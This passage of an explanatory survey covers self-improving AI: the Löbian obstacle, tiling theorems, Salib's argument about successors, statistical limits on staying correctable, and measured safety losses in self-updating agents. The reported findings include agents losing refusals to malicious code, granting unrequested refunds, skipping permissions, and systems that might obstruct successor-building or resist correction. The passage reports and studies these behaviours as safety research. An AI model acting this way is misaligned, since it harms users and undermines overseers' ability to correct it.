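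3. Together with step 1, this means that T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is exactly what L states, so T has proved L.
5. T can therefore prove □L, and by step 3 it can prove P.

P can be any statement, such as "0 = 1" or "deleting every backup is safe". An agent that trusted T in general could therefore prove every action safe, and its rule would no longer forbid anything. A consistent theory, one that never proves a contradiction, can't include this trust. A similar theorem holds for provers with limited time and memory, so the problem doesn't depend on unlimited computing power.

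The agent could still approve a successor if it had checked all the successor's actions in advance, but then the successor could do nothing its maker hadn't already worked out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent to be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. They called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge.

The agent can't reason about its successor the way its makers reason about the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem doesn't show that the successor would be unsafe, and people who accept T's axioms can see that every version acts only on true conclusions.

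### Trust that runs out

An agent can trust a theory weaker than its own. If T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, adding the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true gives a stronger theory, T₁. Adding the same axiom about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor this way, because the sequence has no weaker theory for that successor to use.

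Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand handovers instead of three. Logicians can also define a theory that trusts every numbered theory, but its successor has to use a particular one, such as number one billion, and each later handover lowers the number. Higher infinite levels only postpone the last handover, because every descending chain of levels is finite.

The successors also get worse at mathematics. For example, a Goodstein sequence starts from a whole number and follows a simple rule that usually makes it grow enormously before it falls to zero. T₀ can prove that the sequence from any particular number reaches zero, but only T₁ and the theories above it can prove this for all starting numbers at once.

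The countdown might even be useful to makers who want to stay involved, because a system that started with T₁₀ could approve ten handovers and would then need people to supply a stronger theory.

### Two partial ways out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to hand over control indefinitely without using ever weaker theories. One reverses the chain, so that each theory trusts the next one up. In the simplest version, the first theory can prove that all its proofs also work one level up. Trusting the next level then amounts to trusting itself, and Löb's theorem applies again. To prevent this, they let level *n* trust level *n* + 1 only if the number *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as standard set theory. The agent can check this condition for any particular *n* but can't prove it for every *n*, so it can't carry all its proofs upwards. But the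 agent can now prove that some number encodes a contradiction, so it wrongly concludes that set theory is inconsistent.

The other method adds a number, *k*, whose value the agent never learns. If *k* is above zero, the agent may accept what its successor proves, with *k* reduced by one. People can consistently suppose that *k* is as large as they like. It isn't clear what *k* would mean to an agent in the real world.

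These are technical fixes, and according to the paper's original announcement, they only partly solve the underlying problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge a change to itself.

Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. With proofs, the main risk is that an axiom is false, and this risk doesn't grow with the number of rewrites. He thought proofs suited changes to code that affects how a system represents its goals, because a computer chip is far more predictable than the world outside it.

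Later researchers used the term Vingean reflection for the general problem of how an agent can reason reliably about one more capable than itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats it as part of a wider problem. A real agent is part of its environment, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, whereas traditional theories of rational action place the agent outside its environment and let it model everything in full detail.

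One early proposal, called reflective oracles, lets agents form consistent probabilities about themselves, but it assumes they can see the result of any computation, including their own, in advance. No real computer can do this. A more realistic method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the agent hasn't yet settled. It allows some inconsistency but prevents the kinds that someone betting against the agent could easily exploit.

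### An agent with no reason to change itself

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) followed this up in *Understanding Trust* with theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to change how that later self acts, even when it has the chance.

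Many agents would prefer to change how they make decisions. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying would only lose the agent $10, so an agent that decides by what it now knows will refuse. Such an agent would therefore do better, on average, if it rewrote itself before the toss to pay on heads.

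An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, doesn't need the rewrite. It asks what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned which situation it was in, so it pays on heads anyway. For an agent of this kind that chooses one action at a time, Demski and colleagues prove that:

expected utility of a rewrite ≤ expected utility of the best action that changes nothing in the agent

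The agent therefore has no strict preference for modifying itself, though it may be indifferent. Suppose a robot can rewire itself today so that it will turn left tomorrow. It could instead pretend to rewire itself and then choose to turn left. If it can count on itself to make a choice tomorrow at least as good as the one the rewiring would fix, it loses nothing by leaving the choice open. The proof depends on five assumptions.

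| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fairness | A rewrite that forces a later action is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite and then taking that action |
| Limited rewrites | Each rewrite changes the agent's response to one situation and can't force another rewrite |
| Coordination | The agent is certain that the actions it chooses separately will also work best together |
| Self-knowledge | The agent is certain that it will use the same decision rule later, though it needn't know what it will choose |
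| Faith in later choices | The agent values its later choice at least as highly as the best option, before it knows which option that is |

The coordination assumption excludes some simple cases. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other press is red, it does better on average by pressing red. It could therefore end up with $5, even though a rewrite that made it press green both times would have earned $10.

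The last assumption is even more demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which they admit almost violates the Vingean principle. According to a follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the original theorem assumes logical omniscience, meaning the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The follow-up allows the agent to underestimate its later choices, provided the average size of the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

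The theorem therefore covers agents that have little to gain from improving. They already find the best action, and thinking takes them no time or resources, so a rewrite that only made them faster would not help them. Faster code is one of the main improvements a Gödel machine searches for. The theorem also holds for any utility function, so an agent with a harmful goal would have no more reason to change than one with a good goal.

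Demski and colleagues hope to extend the same idea to people and AI systems. People could justifiably trust a system if they would have no reason to wish it had acted differently. A corrigible system would trust people in the same sense, because it wouldn't prefer to interfere with their decisions to change it or shut it down. A theorem about when a system would trust people this way would be directly relevant to human control, but nobody has yet proved one under realistic assumptions.

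### Whether ordinary reasoning is enough

People change their own habits and train their replacements without proving anything. In an online debate about the Löbian obstacle, a critic with software verification experience argued that people predict themselves and each other fairly reliably without proofs, and asked why AI systems should be different. The critic also pointed out that a system can choose a successor that is easy to reason about. CSER later made a similar argument, that developers can choose programs they can verify.

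A defender of the research replied with a thought experiment in which a computer copy of the critic's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. The defender expected the copy either to lose those values by mistake or to stop early because ordinary reasoning couldn't make it confident enough to continue. To keep the total risk of a billion changes below 1%, each change would need to have less than about a one in 100 billion chance of causing a serious mistake.

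The defender added that nobody today could examine the millionth version in detail, because a much more capable system would have designed it. People would need a general argument that each version builds only safe successors. The early versions would need the same argument, but Löb's theorem prevents them from using it in its simplest form.

The total risk grows with the number of changes. Ten successors that each carry an independent 0.1% risk have a total risk of about 1%, which is high for a catastrophe but which ordinary engineering methods could address. The defender's argument is much stronger for a system that makes a billion changes without anyone stopping to check it.

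Makers could also require the system to prove only that its successor will follow the same rule and act on proofs in T, not that the successor's actions will be safe. The system could do that by examining the successor's code. People who accept T would then conclude for themselves that the successor's actions will be safe. The system could never improve T or the rule on its own, but people would stay in charge of both, which matter most. The Löbian obstacle is therefore mainly a problem for systems that have to prove their successors safe without human help.

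Another critic, commenting on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's announcement, thought there might be ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so work on one of them would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that even a flawed model lets researchers state exactly what it can't do. Describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from building a good chess computer, he said, but someone who can't even describe that is confused about the game. He acknowledged that the comparison might not hold for self-modifying AI.

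The leading systems of 2026 learn from data and act without waiting for proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from helping to build successors. The theorem also doesn't protect people from an unsafe system that accepts ordinary evidence about its successor. The safety of the process then depends on how often that evidence is misleading and whether people can see it too.

### A reason not to build a successor

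The law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI system would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger system to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the hardware that the first one runs on, and the first one can't stop it.

Copying the maker's goal into the successor may not solve the problem. If the goal gives a system credit only for paper clips it makes itself, the maker and its successor would compete for the same steel. The maker could avoid this by giving both systems a shared goal or by editing its own code. But Salib warns in a shorter version of the paper that a system's values might still drift as it improves. The new version would then have reason to keep its new values, so the old one couldn't count on reversing the drift.

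Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving oneself, recognising the danger, and making a more capable system share one's goals. A system should hold back if it recognises the danger before it can make its successor share its goals, but it may go ahead if it can improve itself before it recognises the danger. Salib thinks the safer order is more likely, because human-level intelligence seems to be enough to recognise the danger, while people haven't yet solved the alignment problem. In May 2024 he predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI systems reached roughly human level, at least if the decision were up to the systems.

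How cautious this makes a system depends on its alternatives. Suppose it assigns a value of 6 to continuing unchanged, 10 to a successor with the same goal and 0 to a successor with a different goal. It should build the successor only if it is more than 60% sure that the goal will survive. If a successor with the same goal were worth 100 instead of 10, the system would need to be only a little more than 6% sure. The threshold also falls if the system's makers are about to replace it anyway. If it values their replacement at 1 and its own successor with the same goal at 10, it needs to be only a little more than 10% sure that the goal will survive.

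Competition could also weaken the effect. Even if 99 systems out of 100 hold back, the one that doesn't care about its successor's goals may still build a successor. Salib answers that AI systems may cooperate more easily than people do to prevent this, and he cites research in algorithmic game theory. But people might not welcome such cooperation, because AI systems might also, as Carlsmith worries, collude with the systems they guard.

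If Salib is right, a runaway series of self-improvements is less likely, but human control isn't necessarily easier. A system with reason to avoid a more capable successor also has reason to obstruct people who are building one. Progress on the problem Demski and colleagues study could help a safe system stay safe, but it could also remove a misaligned system's reason not to build a successor. Much would depend on whether people solved the alignment problem first.

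### How developers build successors now

AI systems already help build their successors. At the leading developers, they write much of the code and do some of the research.

Salib predicted a plateau based on what AI systems would do if the choice were theirs, but people still direct AI development. Researchers decide which tasks to give AI agents, and companies decide which models to train and release. His argument would matter more if people let AI systems make these decisions.

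## When self-improvement stops a system learning from correction

Developers steer an AI system largely by rating its answers and pointing out its mistakes. They cannot correct every action in advance, so this oversight works only if the system generalises from a limited number of corrections. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) asked when an agent that keeps improving itself loses that ability. They used statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs before success on those examples is good evidence of success on new cases.

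### Why a model that fits everything learns nothing

Suppose an assistant pays its owner's bills, and the owner wants it to ask before making large payments. She corrects it on three bills, saying it should have paid the £50 and £80 ones without asking but should have asked about the £200 one. If the assistant considers only rules of the form "ask above a certain amount", it will put the cut-off somewhere between £80 and £200. It will then ask about a £250 bill, although none of her corrections was about a bill that large.

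Now suppose the assistant can adopt any list of amounts to ask about. A list with only £200 on it fits all three corrections, and so does a list with £200 and £250. For every list that fits and includes £250, another fits without it, so the assistant can't tell from the corrections whether to ask about a £250 bill. Because it could have fitted any other three corrections just as easily, even nonsensical ones, its perfect record on these three is no evidence that it has understood anything.

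Learning theorists call this flexibility capacity. A common measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs for which a family of models can produce every possible pattern of labels. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label any single bill either way, but no cut-off rule requires asking about the £50 bill and not the £80 one. Lists can produce every pattern for any number of bills, so their VC dimension is infinite.

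A family is learnable, in the sense Wang and colleagues use, if people can name in advance a number of examples that will be enough whatever the data look like. "Enough" means that the learner will very probably end up almost as accurate as the best model in the family. For a family with VC dimension *K*, *m* examples and a chance δ that the guarantee fails, the standard result is:

gap between error on the examples and error on new cases ≤ *c* × √((*K* + log(1/δ)) ÷ *m*)

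Here *c* is a fixed constant. If *c* is 1 and δ is 5%, 1,000 examples keep the gap within about 11 percentage points when *K* is 10, and within 32 points when *K* is 100. When *K* is 1,000, the formula allows a gap of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

### Five things an agent can change

Learning theory usually assumes that the family of models is fixed before any data arrive, but a self-improving agent may change that family as it learns. Wang and colleagues divide the possible changes into five types.

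| What the agent changes | Example | Effect on what it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | A spam filter switches to a faster training method | The family stays the same, though the agent may pick a method that suits its examples only by luck |
| Representation | A bookkeeping agent starts to consider dates as well as amounts | The family grows |
| Architecture | A model gains extra layers, or an agent gains a new way to route work between tools | The family may grow |
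| Substrate, meaning the machine and its memory | An assistant moves to a device with less memory | Equivalent computers make no difference, but too little memory can prevent learning |
| Approval of edits | An agent drops its requirement for a second test | More of the other changes get through |

Memory matters because a learner has to store what it learns. Wang and colleagues prove that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can't reliably learn a cut-off that could be any whole number, even though cut-off rules have a VC dimension of only 1.

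Under the main theorem, guarantees that hold for every data distribution remain valid if and only if the set of all models that the agent's own editing rule could lead it to adopt has a finite VC dimension. This set is larger than the agent's present family of models but may be much smaller than the set of everything the agent could conceivably become.

If the set has a limit *K*, the formula covers all the models in it at once, so the guarantee holds wherever the agent ends up and however it chose its edits. If there is no limit, then however many examples people specify in advance, the agent might reach a family that needs more.

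Limiting each version separately isn't enough. Suppose each version of the bill-paying assistant contains one fixed list. One list can produce only one pattern of labels, so each version has a VC dimension of 0. But if the assistant may replace its list with any other, it can still fit any corrections it gets.

### A series of improvements that goes too far

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. It classifies each number by whether a polynomial curve is above or below zero at that point. A polynomial of degree *d* crosses zero at most *d* times, so the family of these classifiers has a VC dimension of *d* + 1. The learner picks its training method from a short list, which doesn't change the family, but it also raises the degree by one whenever this increases its utility on the data it has.

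Suppose the true rule is a single cut-off at zero, and the learner has 20 evenly spaced examples, three of which are mislabelled and well apart from one another. To fit one wrong label, the curve has to cross zero on both sides of it, so the learner raises the curve's degree by two at a time. If the curve crosses midway between neighbouring examples, the learner misclassifies about a twentieth of the range for each wrong label it fits.

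| Degree | VC dimension | Examples fitted, out of 20 | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 17 | About 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | About 95% |
| 5 | 6 | 19 | About 90% |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | About 85% |

The learner can prove that each step improves its score. Wang and colleagues adapt a rule from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, under which their agents make an edit only after proving that it brings an immediate gain. Every edit in the table would pass this test, because the proof covers only the 20 examples and not new cases. By degree 19, the family could fit any labels on these examples, so a perfect fit would no longer be evidence that the learner will do well on new cases.

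It isn't obvious why the learner would go that far, since it has no mistakes left to fix after degree 7. In one proof, Wang and colleagues supply a reason by giving the agent a bonus for capacity itself. Developers might do the same by accident, for instance by rewarding an agent for building larger models. New examples with wrong labels could also keep the degree rising, but the amount of data would then rise too. The theorem shows what an agent would lose if its capacity grew without limit, and whether it grows that way depends on what its utility function rewards.

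### A required gain and a cap

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept an edit only if it passes two tests:

1. The new model must make fewer errors than the old one on validation data, which the agent doesn't train on. The improvement must be at least 2ε + τ.
2. Everything the new version can represent must lie within a family chosen in advance, whose capacity is capped at a level suited to the amount of training data.

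Here ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any model in the capped family, and τ is the real improvement the makers want from each edit. If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1, an edit must cut the validation error by 7 points, say from 30% to 23%. The old model's true error is then at least 27% and the new one's is at most 26%, so the real improvement is at least one point.

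With high probability, every accepted edit brings such a gain, and the final model is nearly as accurate as the best one in its final family. These guarantees require many validation examples. If *c* is 1, δ is 5% and the cap is 10, an ε of 3 points takes about 14,000, and raising the cap to 1,000 increases that to about 1.1 million. The test also rejects many real but small improvements. If the agent's true error starts at 30% and can't fall below 10%, it can make at most three edits that each cut the validation error by 7 points.

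The cap matters because the agent keeps reusing the same validation data. *PACE* (2026) describes how an agent that accepts any edit with a higher score keeps changing itself in response to noise, because some edits score higher by luck even when no real improvement is available. A larger validation set only postpones the problem. The margin in Wang and colleagues' rule covers every model in the capped family at once, so it still works however many edits the agent tries.

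*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives a way to prevent false improvements without a cap. With a chosen probability, its method accepts only real improvements, and it doesn't limit how the agent comes up with edits. The validation set must be independent of everything that shaped the search at the start, and it may influence the search only through decisions to accept or reject edits. *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, divides a fixed total risk of error among all the edits an agent will ever make. Both methods address whether accepted edits were improvements, but neither guarantees that the resulting agent will generalise from the next few hundred corrections, as it must if people are to keep steering it.

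None of these tests can make up for a score that measures the wrong thing. In the series of updates Moser and colleagues constructed, the benchmark's time limit excludes slow but correct answers. Ten updates raise the benchmark score from 0 to 10 while the number of tasks the system can solve falls from 20 to 10. Validation data with the same time limit would also exclude those answers.

Wang and colleagues' guarantee also requires the training and validation data to come from the same unchanging source as the cases the agent will face. The agent must either be unable to edit the two tests or be limited to edits that preserve the cap. Makers can raise the cap as they collect more data, but they get a separate guarantee for each amount of data rather than one that lasts indefinitely.

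### Behaving well while becoming harder to correct

The same researchers, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), applied these ideas to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that most safety methods certify how a system behaves at one moment, but a system that can change how it learns might pass every test now and still be harder to correct later. They call a system teachable if, after any changes it is allowed to make, it can still take in new human information and apply it generally. They accept that present controls are necessary. The abstract in the conference's listing, *Position*, more bluntly describes existing safety work as aiming at the wrong main target for self-improving agents.

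Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent had a motive to resist correction, but a system could lose teachability without one. Wang and colleagues describe several ways this might happen:

- Its capacity outgrows the supply of corrections, and it treats each correction as a special case.
- It drops concepts that don't help its score, such as consent, and can no longer make sense of corrections that depend on them.
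- It changes its update rule so that corrections count for less than success at its task.
- It starts rejecting edits that would make it easier to correct.

Their earlier theorem supports only the first of these, because it concerns capacity that grows too large. In the others, the system mostly becomes too narrow or too rigid. An assistant that could represent only the rule "always pay" would have a VC dimension of 0 and so satisfy the theorem's cap on capacity. It would be as accurate as the best model in its family, since that family contains only one model, but no correction could teach it to ask. Wang and colleagues therefore also propose a minimum level of teachability. They would reject any edit that takes the system below it, even if the edit improves performance.

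An experiment tested part of the argument on an artificial classification task. One learner stopped training when its step mass, the sum of the sizes of all its training steps, reached a fixed limit. Another kept training. Both then received the same limited set of corrections, and the experiment measured how much each improved on related cases it hadn't seen.

| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Kept training |
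|---|---|---|
| Step mass | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% ± 0.4 | 91.5% ± 0.5 |
| Accuracy on data from a changed source | 36.9% ± 5.8 | 37.0% ± 5.3 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy after correction | 62.9% ± 4.4 | 62.0% ± 4.1 |
| Gain from correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of change in the weights | 0.080 ± 0.052 | 0.061 ± 0.039 |

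Accuracy barely changed, while the gap between test and training loss nearly doubled and the gain from correction fell by about 12%. Wang and colleagues call this a toy study and emphasise the consistent direction of the results. But the differences in the loss gap and in the response to correction are smaller than the ± ranges, so they could easily be due to chance. The corrections also helped both learners very little.

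The experiment doesn't test the theorem either. The family of models stayed the same throughout, and neither learner modified itself. The only difference was that one trained for longer. Wang and colleagues cite stronger evidence for the general concern from Dohare and colleagues, who reported in *Nature* in 2024 that neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new data. This happens without self-modification, so developers have reason to check for it in any system that keeps learning.

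One of the paper's proposals is useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. After each major change, testers would give the system a fixed batch of corrections and measure how much its behaviour shifts. The owner of the bill-paying assistant could correct a copy on three bills and then see how it handles fifty others. A copy that changes its behaviour only on those three has not generalised from the corrections. This test would detect both an assistant that memorises exceptions and one that ignores corrections, but only for the kinds of correction the testers try.

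Wang and colleagues also suggest reserving part of a model for corrections so that ordinary training can't use it up, though they concede that this may reduce performance. A system that is easy to correct is also easier for a mistaken or malicious person to mislead, so developers would have to control who can use the reserved part.

### Why large networks do better than the theory predicts

The main objection to the theorem is that large neural networks already break the rule of thumb behind it. Large language models generalise well, even though their VC dimension implies that they should overfit massively. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that the upper limit standard formulas put on such models' error is often above 100%, which is uninformative. Extra capacity can even help, whereas in the polynomial example each increase made the learner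 worse. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) explains that error on new cases can start falling again once a model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. One explanation is that the usual training methods tend to find simple models among the many that fit.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single very large model may generalise well, but argue that an agent which keeps expanding "accumulates risk that no implicit bias can reliably rescue", where implicit bias means this tendency towards simple models. They don't prove this, and the theorem doesn't imply it. Developers have enlarged language models many times, and the larger ones have mostly generalised better. But people chose each enlargement, usually added more data and tested the result, so this record is weak evidence about an agent that expands on its own.

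Other guarantees don't depend on the size of the family. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes bounds that depend on which models are likely, and these are meaningful even for models with billions of parameters. The guarantee is strong if a model fits the data well and can be compressed into a small file. For example, if a model with any number of weights compresses to 10,000 bits and trains on a million independent examples, a standard bound of this kind puts its true error at most about 6 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence.

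An agent with no cap on its capacity could still have a guarantee of this kind. The guarantee would be weaker if the agent ended up with a more complicated model, and nobody would know its strength until training was over. According to the theorem, people could not name beforehand a number of examples that would be enough for every possible source of data. The agent may still learn well from the data it actually receives. In the polynomial example, a learner that added a degree only when the gain was large enough would stay at degree 1 even without a cap.

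Taken literally, the theorem's condition for failure never arises on a real computer with fixed storage. A system with a million bits of memory can hold at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different models, so its VC dimension is at most a million. If an agent can edit only its own prompt, and the prompt is limited to 1,000 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, its VC dimension on yes-or-no tasks is at most about 16,600.

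That limit is little help to an owner who has time for only 200 corrections. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the huge number of possible prompts can make the usual guarantees meaningless, especially with few examples. It gets useful guarantees by starting from better information about which prompts are likely to work. For real systems, then, the number of corrections relative to capacity and how strongly the system favours simple explanations both matter more than whether capacity is finite. The theorem gives makers a reason to monitor both, but they can't use it to predict at what point a particular system will stop learning from correction.

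Experiments with current agents show that learning from feedback can go wrong well before any theoretical limit is the obvious cause. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examines two methods by which agents write themselves notes about past tasks. The agents got worse when they were strong to begin with or when tasks came in random order. Results also varied so much between runs that a single run could be misleading about progress. The paper attributes part of the problem to underspecification, meaning that the same experience supports several lessons, as the three bills did for the assistant that could adopt any list. Its remedy is to give the agent more information when it writes its notes, and it recommends checking those notes before the agent relies on them.

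## Measured loss of safety in agents that update themselves

An agent's task scores fall if its notes make it worse at its work, but they may stay the same or even rise if the notes make it less safe. Since 2025, several groups have looked for this loss of safety by comparing agents' safety test results with and without the agents' own updates.

An update can change an agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow (the series of steps and model calls that leads to an answer). Only changing the weights requires retraining, so developers can make the other three kinds of update even when the model runs on another company's servers.

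### Code rewriting in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that edits the code around a language model but not the model itself. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses tests instead of the proofs his design required. The system began with one simple coding agent that could run commands and view or replace whole files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed an improvement and edited its code to create a new version. This version joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

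The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but the improvements carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the first agent scored 19% and the best 59.5%. Performance dropped twice along the line of descent to the best agent. Schmidhuber's machine could have accepted those drops only with a proof that they would lead to gains later.

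The tests used to score the agents measured only coding. Zhang and colleagues ran every version in isolation, limited its running time, kept a record of each change and found no harmful behaviour. But they warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify a fault from one version to the next.

### Safety scores before and after

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested all four kinds of update on existing systems. They call it misevolution when an agent's updates lead to behaviour nobody intended. The table gives some of their main comparisons.

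| What changed | System | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, smaller coding model | Safe responses to harmful requests | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, smaller coding model | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
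| Workflow | AFlow, which redesigns workflows | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute Zero, a single model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues tested four such models, and all four became less safe on every test. When they repeated the training and measured safety every ten steps, they found that it declined gradually. SEAgent learns to use a computer by practising the steps it recently got wrong. It became less safe in eight of ten categories, stayed the same in one and improved in one. On tests with phishing websites, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

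SE-Agent's weights did not change, but it saved strategies from three rounds of software repair. When those strategies were in its prompt, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded in a quarter of cases.

In a second memory experiment, researchers gave seven leading models a history of past actions and the ratings those actions had earned. In one customer-service example, refunds had earned high ratings, so the agent began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. None of the models made an unsafe choice without the history, but with it they did so in about 72% of cases on average. The researchers had written the histories, so this figure measures how readily models follow a misleading pattern, not how often ordinary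 work produces one.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, during which the agent built up its own history. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Testing the agent at round 50 would not have revealed the coming drop in safety.

The workflow may have refused less often because it chose among several answers. AFlow started with one model call per answer and, after 20 revisions, ended with a workflow that wrote three answers and picked one. Shao and colleagues found that the picking step tended to select more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful. If each attempt had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the picking step always chose an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse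 only when all three attempts were refusals. That would happen 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, close to the 5.6% they measured. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine also learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best, and its coding score wouldn't have revealed a fall in refusals.

The evidence on tools doesn't compare an agent with its earlier self. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for a similar but more sensitive one. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. For example, one agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. When it reused the tool on medical records, it left in ages and postal codes, which can identify patients. In another test,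 agents turned public software projects into tools without noticing the malicious code hidden in them, and even the best model refused only 7.3% of the projects. This weakness is serious, but an agent could have it before it updates itself at all.

### Why nobody has to intend the loss

Most self-updating agents keep whatever helped them finish a task, so they collect many lessons about how to do things and few about when not to. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether this alone could make an agent less safe. They gave seven models saved experience from harmless web and household tasks, without changing their weights. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three tests. On a test of harmful browser tasks, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from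 17% to 23%.

Saved experience also makes the prompt longer, and a longer prompt alone can affect a model. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with these instructions and 51% with experience it had gathered as it worked, so the content of the experience caused most of the increase.

Some of the increase came from greater competence. In the household tests, the experience sometimes only helped an agent write its commands in the right format, so it completed a harmful task that it would otherwise have failed. This was the main reason in 18% to 39% of the cases that changed from safe to unsafe, depending on the model. These agents may have been no more willing to do harm than before, but their old safety results had still become misleading.

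Shao and colleagues suspect that current models' safety training is shallow and therefore easily weakened, that agents trust their own past too much, and that repeated feedback strengthens agents' focus on reaching the goal. They didn't test these explanations separately. Earlier researchers had found that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, so safety may decline even if the agent doesn't choose what it learns from.

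These results support the claim that a safety check can go out of date even if the agent has no wish to escape. People built the update procedures and told the agents to improve at ordinary tasks, and the safety losses were a side effect, so the results don't show that agents remove their limits on purpose. A few saved notes were enough to cause the losses, without the unlimited growth in capacity that Wang and colleagues' theorem describes.

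### Whether the update caused the failure

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so an agent might fail a safety test after an update by chance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by pairing each self-updating agent with a similar one that couldn't update itself. Both worked as the personal assistant of a fictional user, with 89 files of emails, appointments, health records and other private data.

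The updating agent first did five ordinary tasks and received feedback. It could respond by changing either its standing instructions, its handling of memory or its tools. The researchers then switched updating off and gave both agents five safety tests, all of which an agent could complete without doing harm. The tests covered invasions of privacy, invented facts, skipped permissions, and rules or information carried over into settings where they didn't belong. The researchers ran 48 such sequences on each of three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna), for 720 tests in all.

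Das and colleagues blamed a failure on the updates only if the agent that did not update itself stayed safe on the same test and a judge model could trace the failure to an earlier update. By this standard, the updating agents failed 316 of the 720 tests, or 43.9%. They also completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the agents that did not update themselves.

The comparison with zero is misleading by itself, because the researchers had searched for tests that would separate the two agents. They started with tests that the agent without updates passed. A program then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that only the updating agent would fail. Das and colleagues therefore also reported the results for every version they tried:

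| Result on the same version of a test | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Only the updating agent failed | 514 |
| Only the agent without updates failed | 242 |
| Both failed | 591 |
| Neither failed | 2,088 |
| Total | 3,435 |

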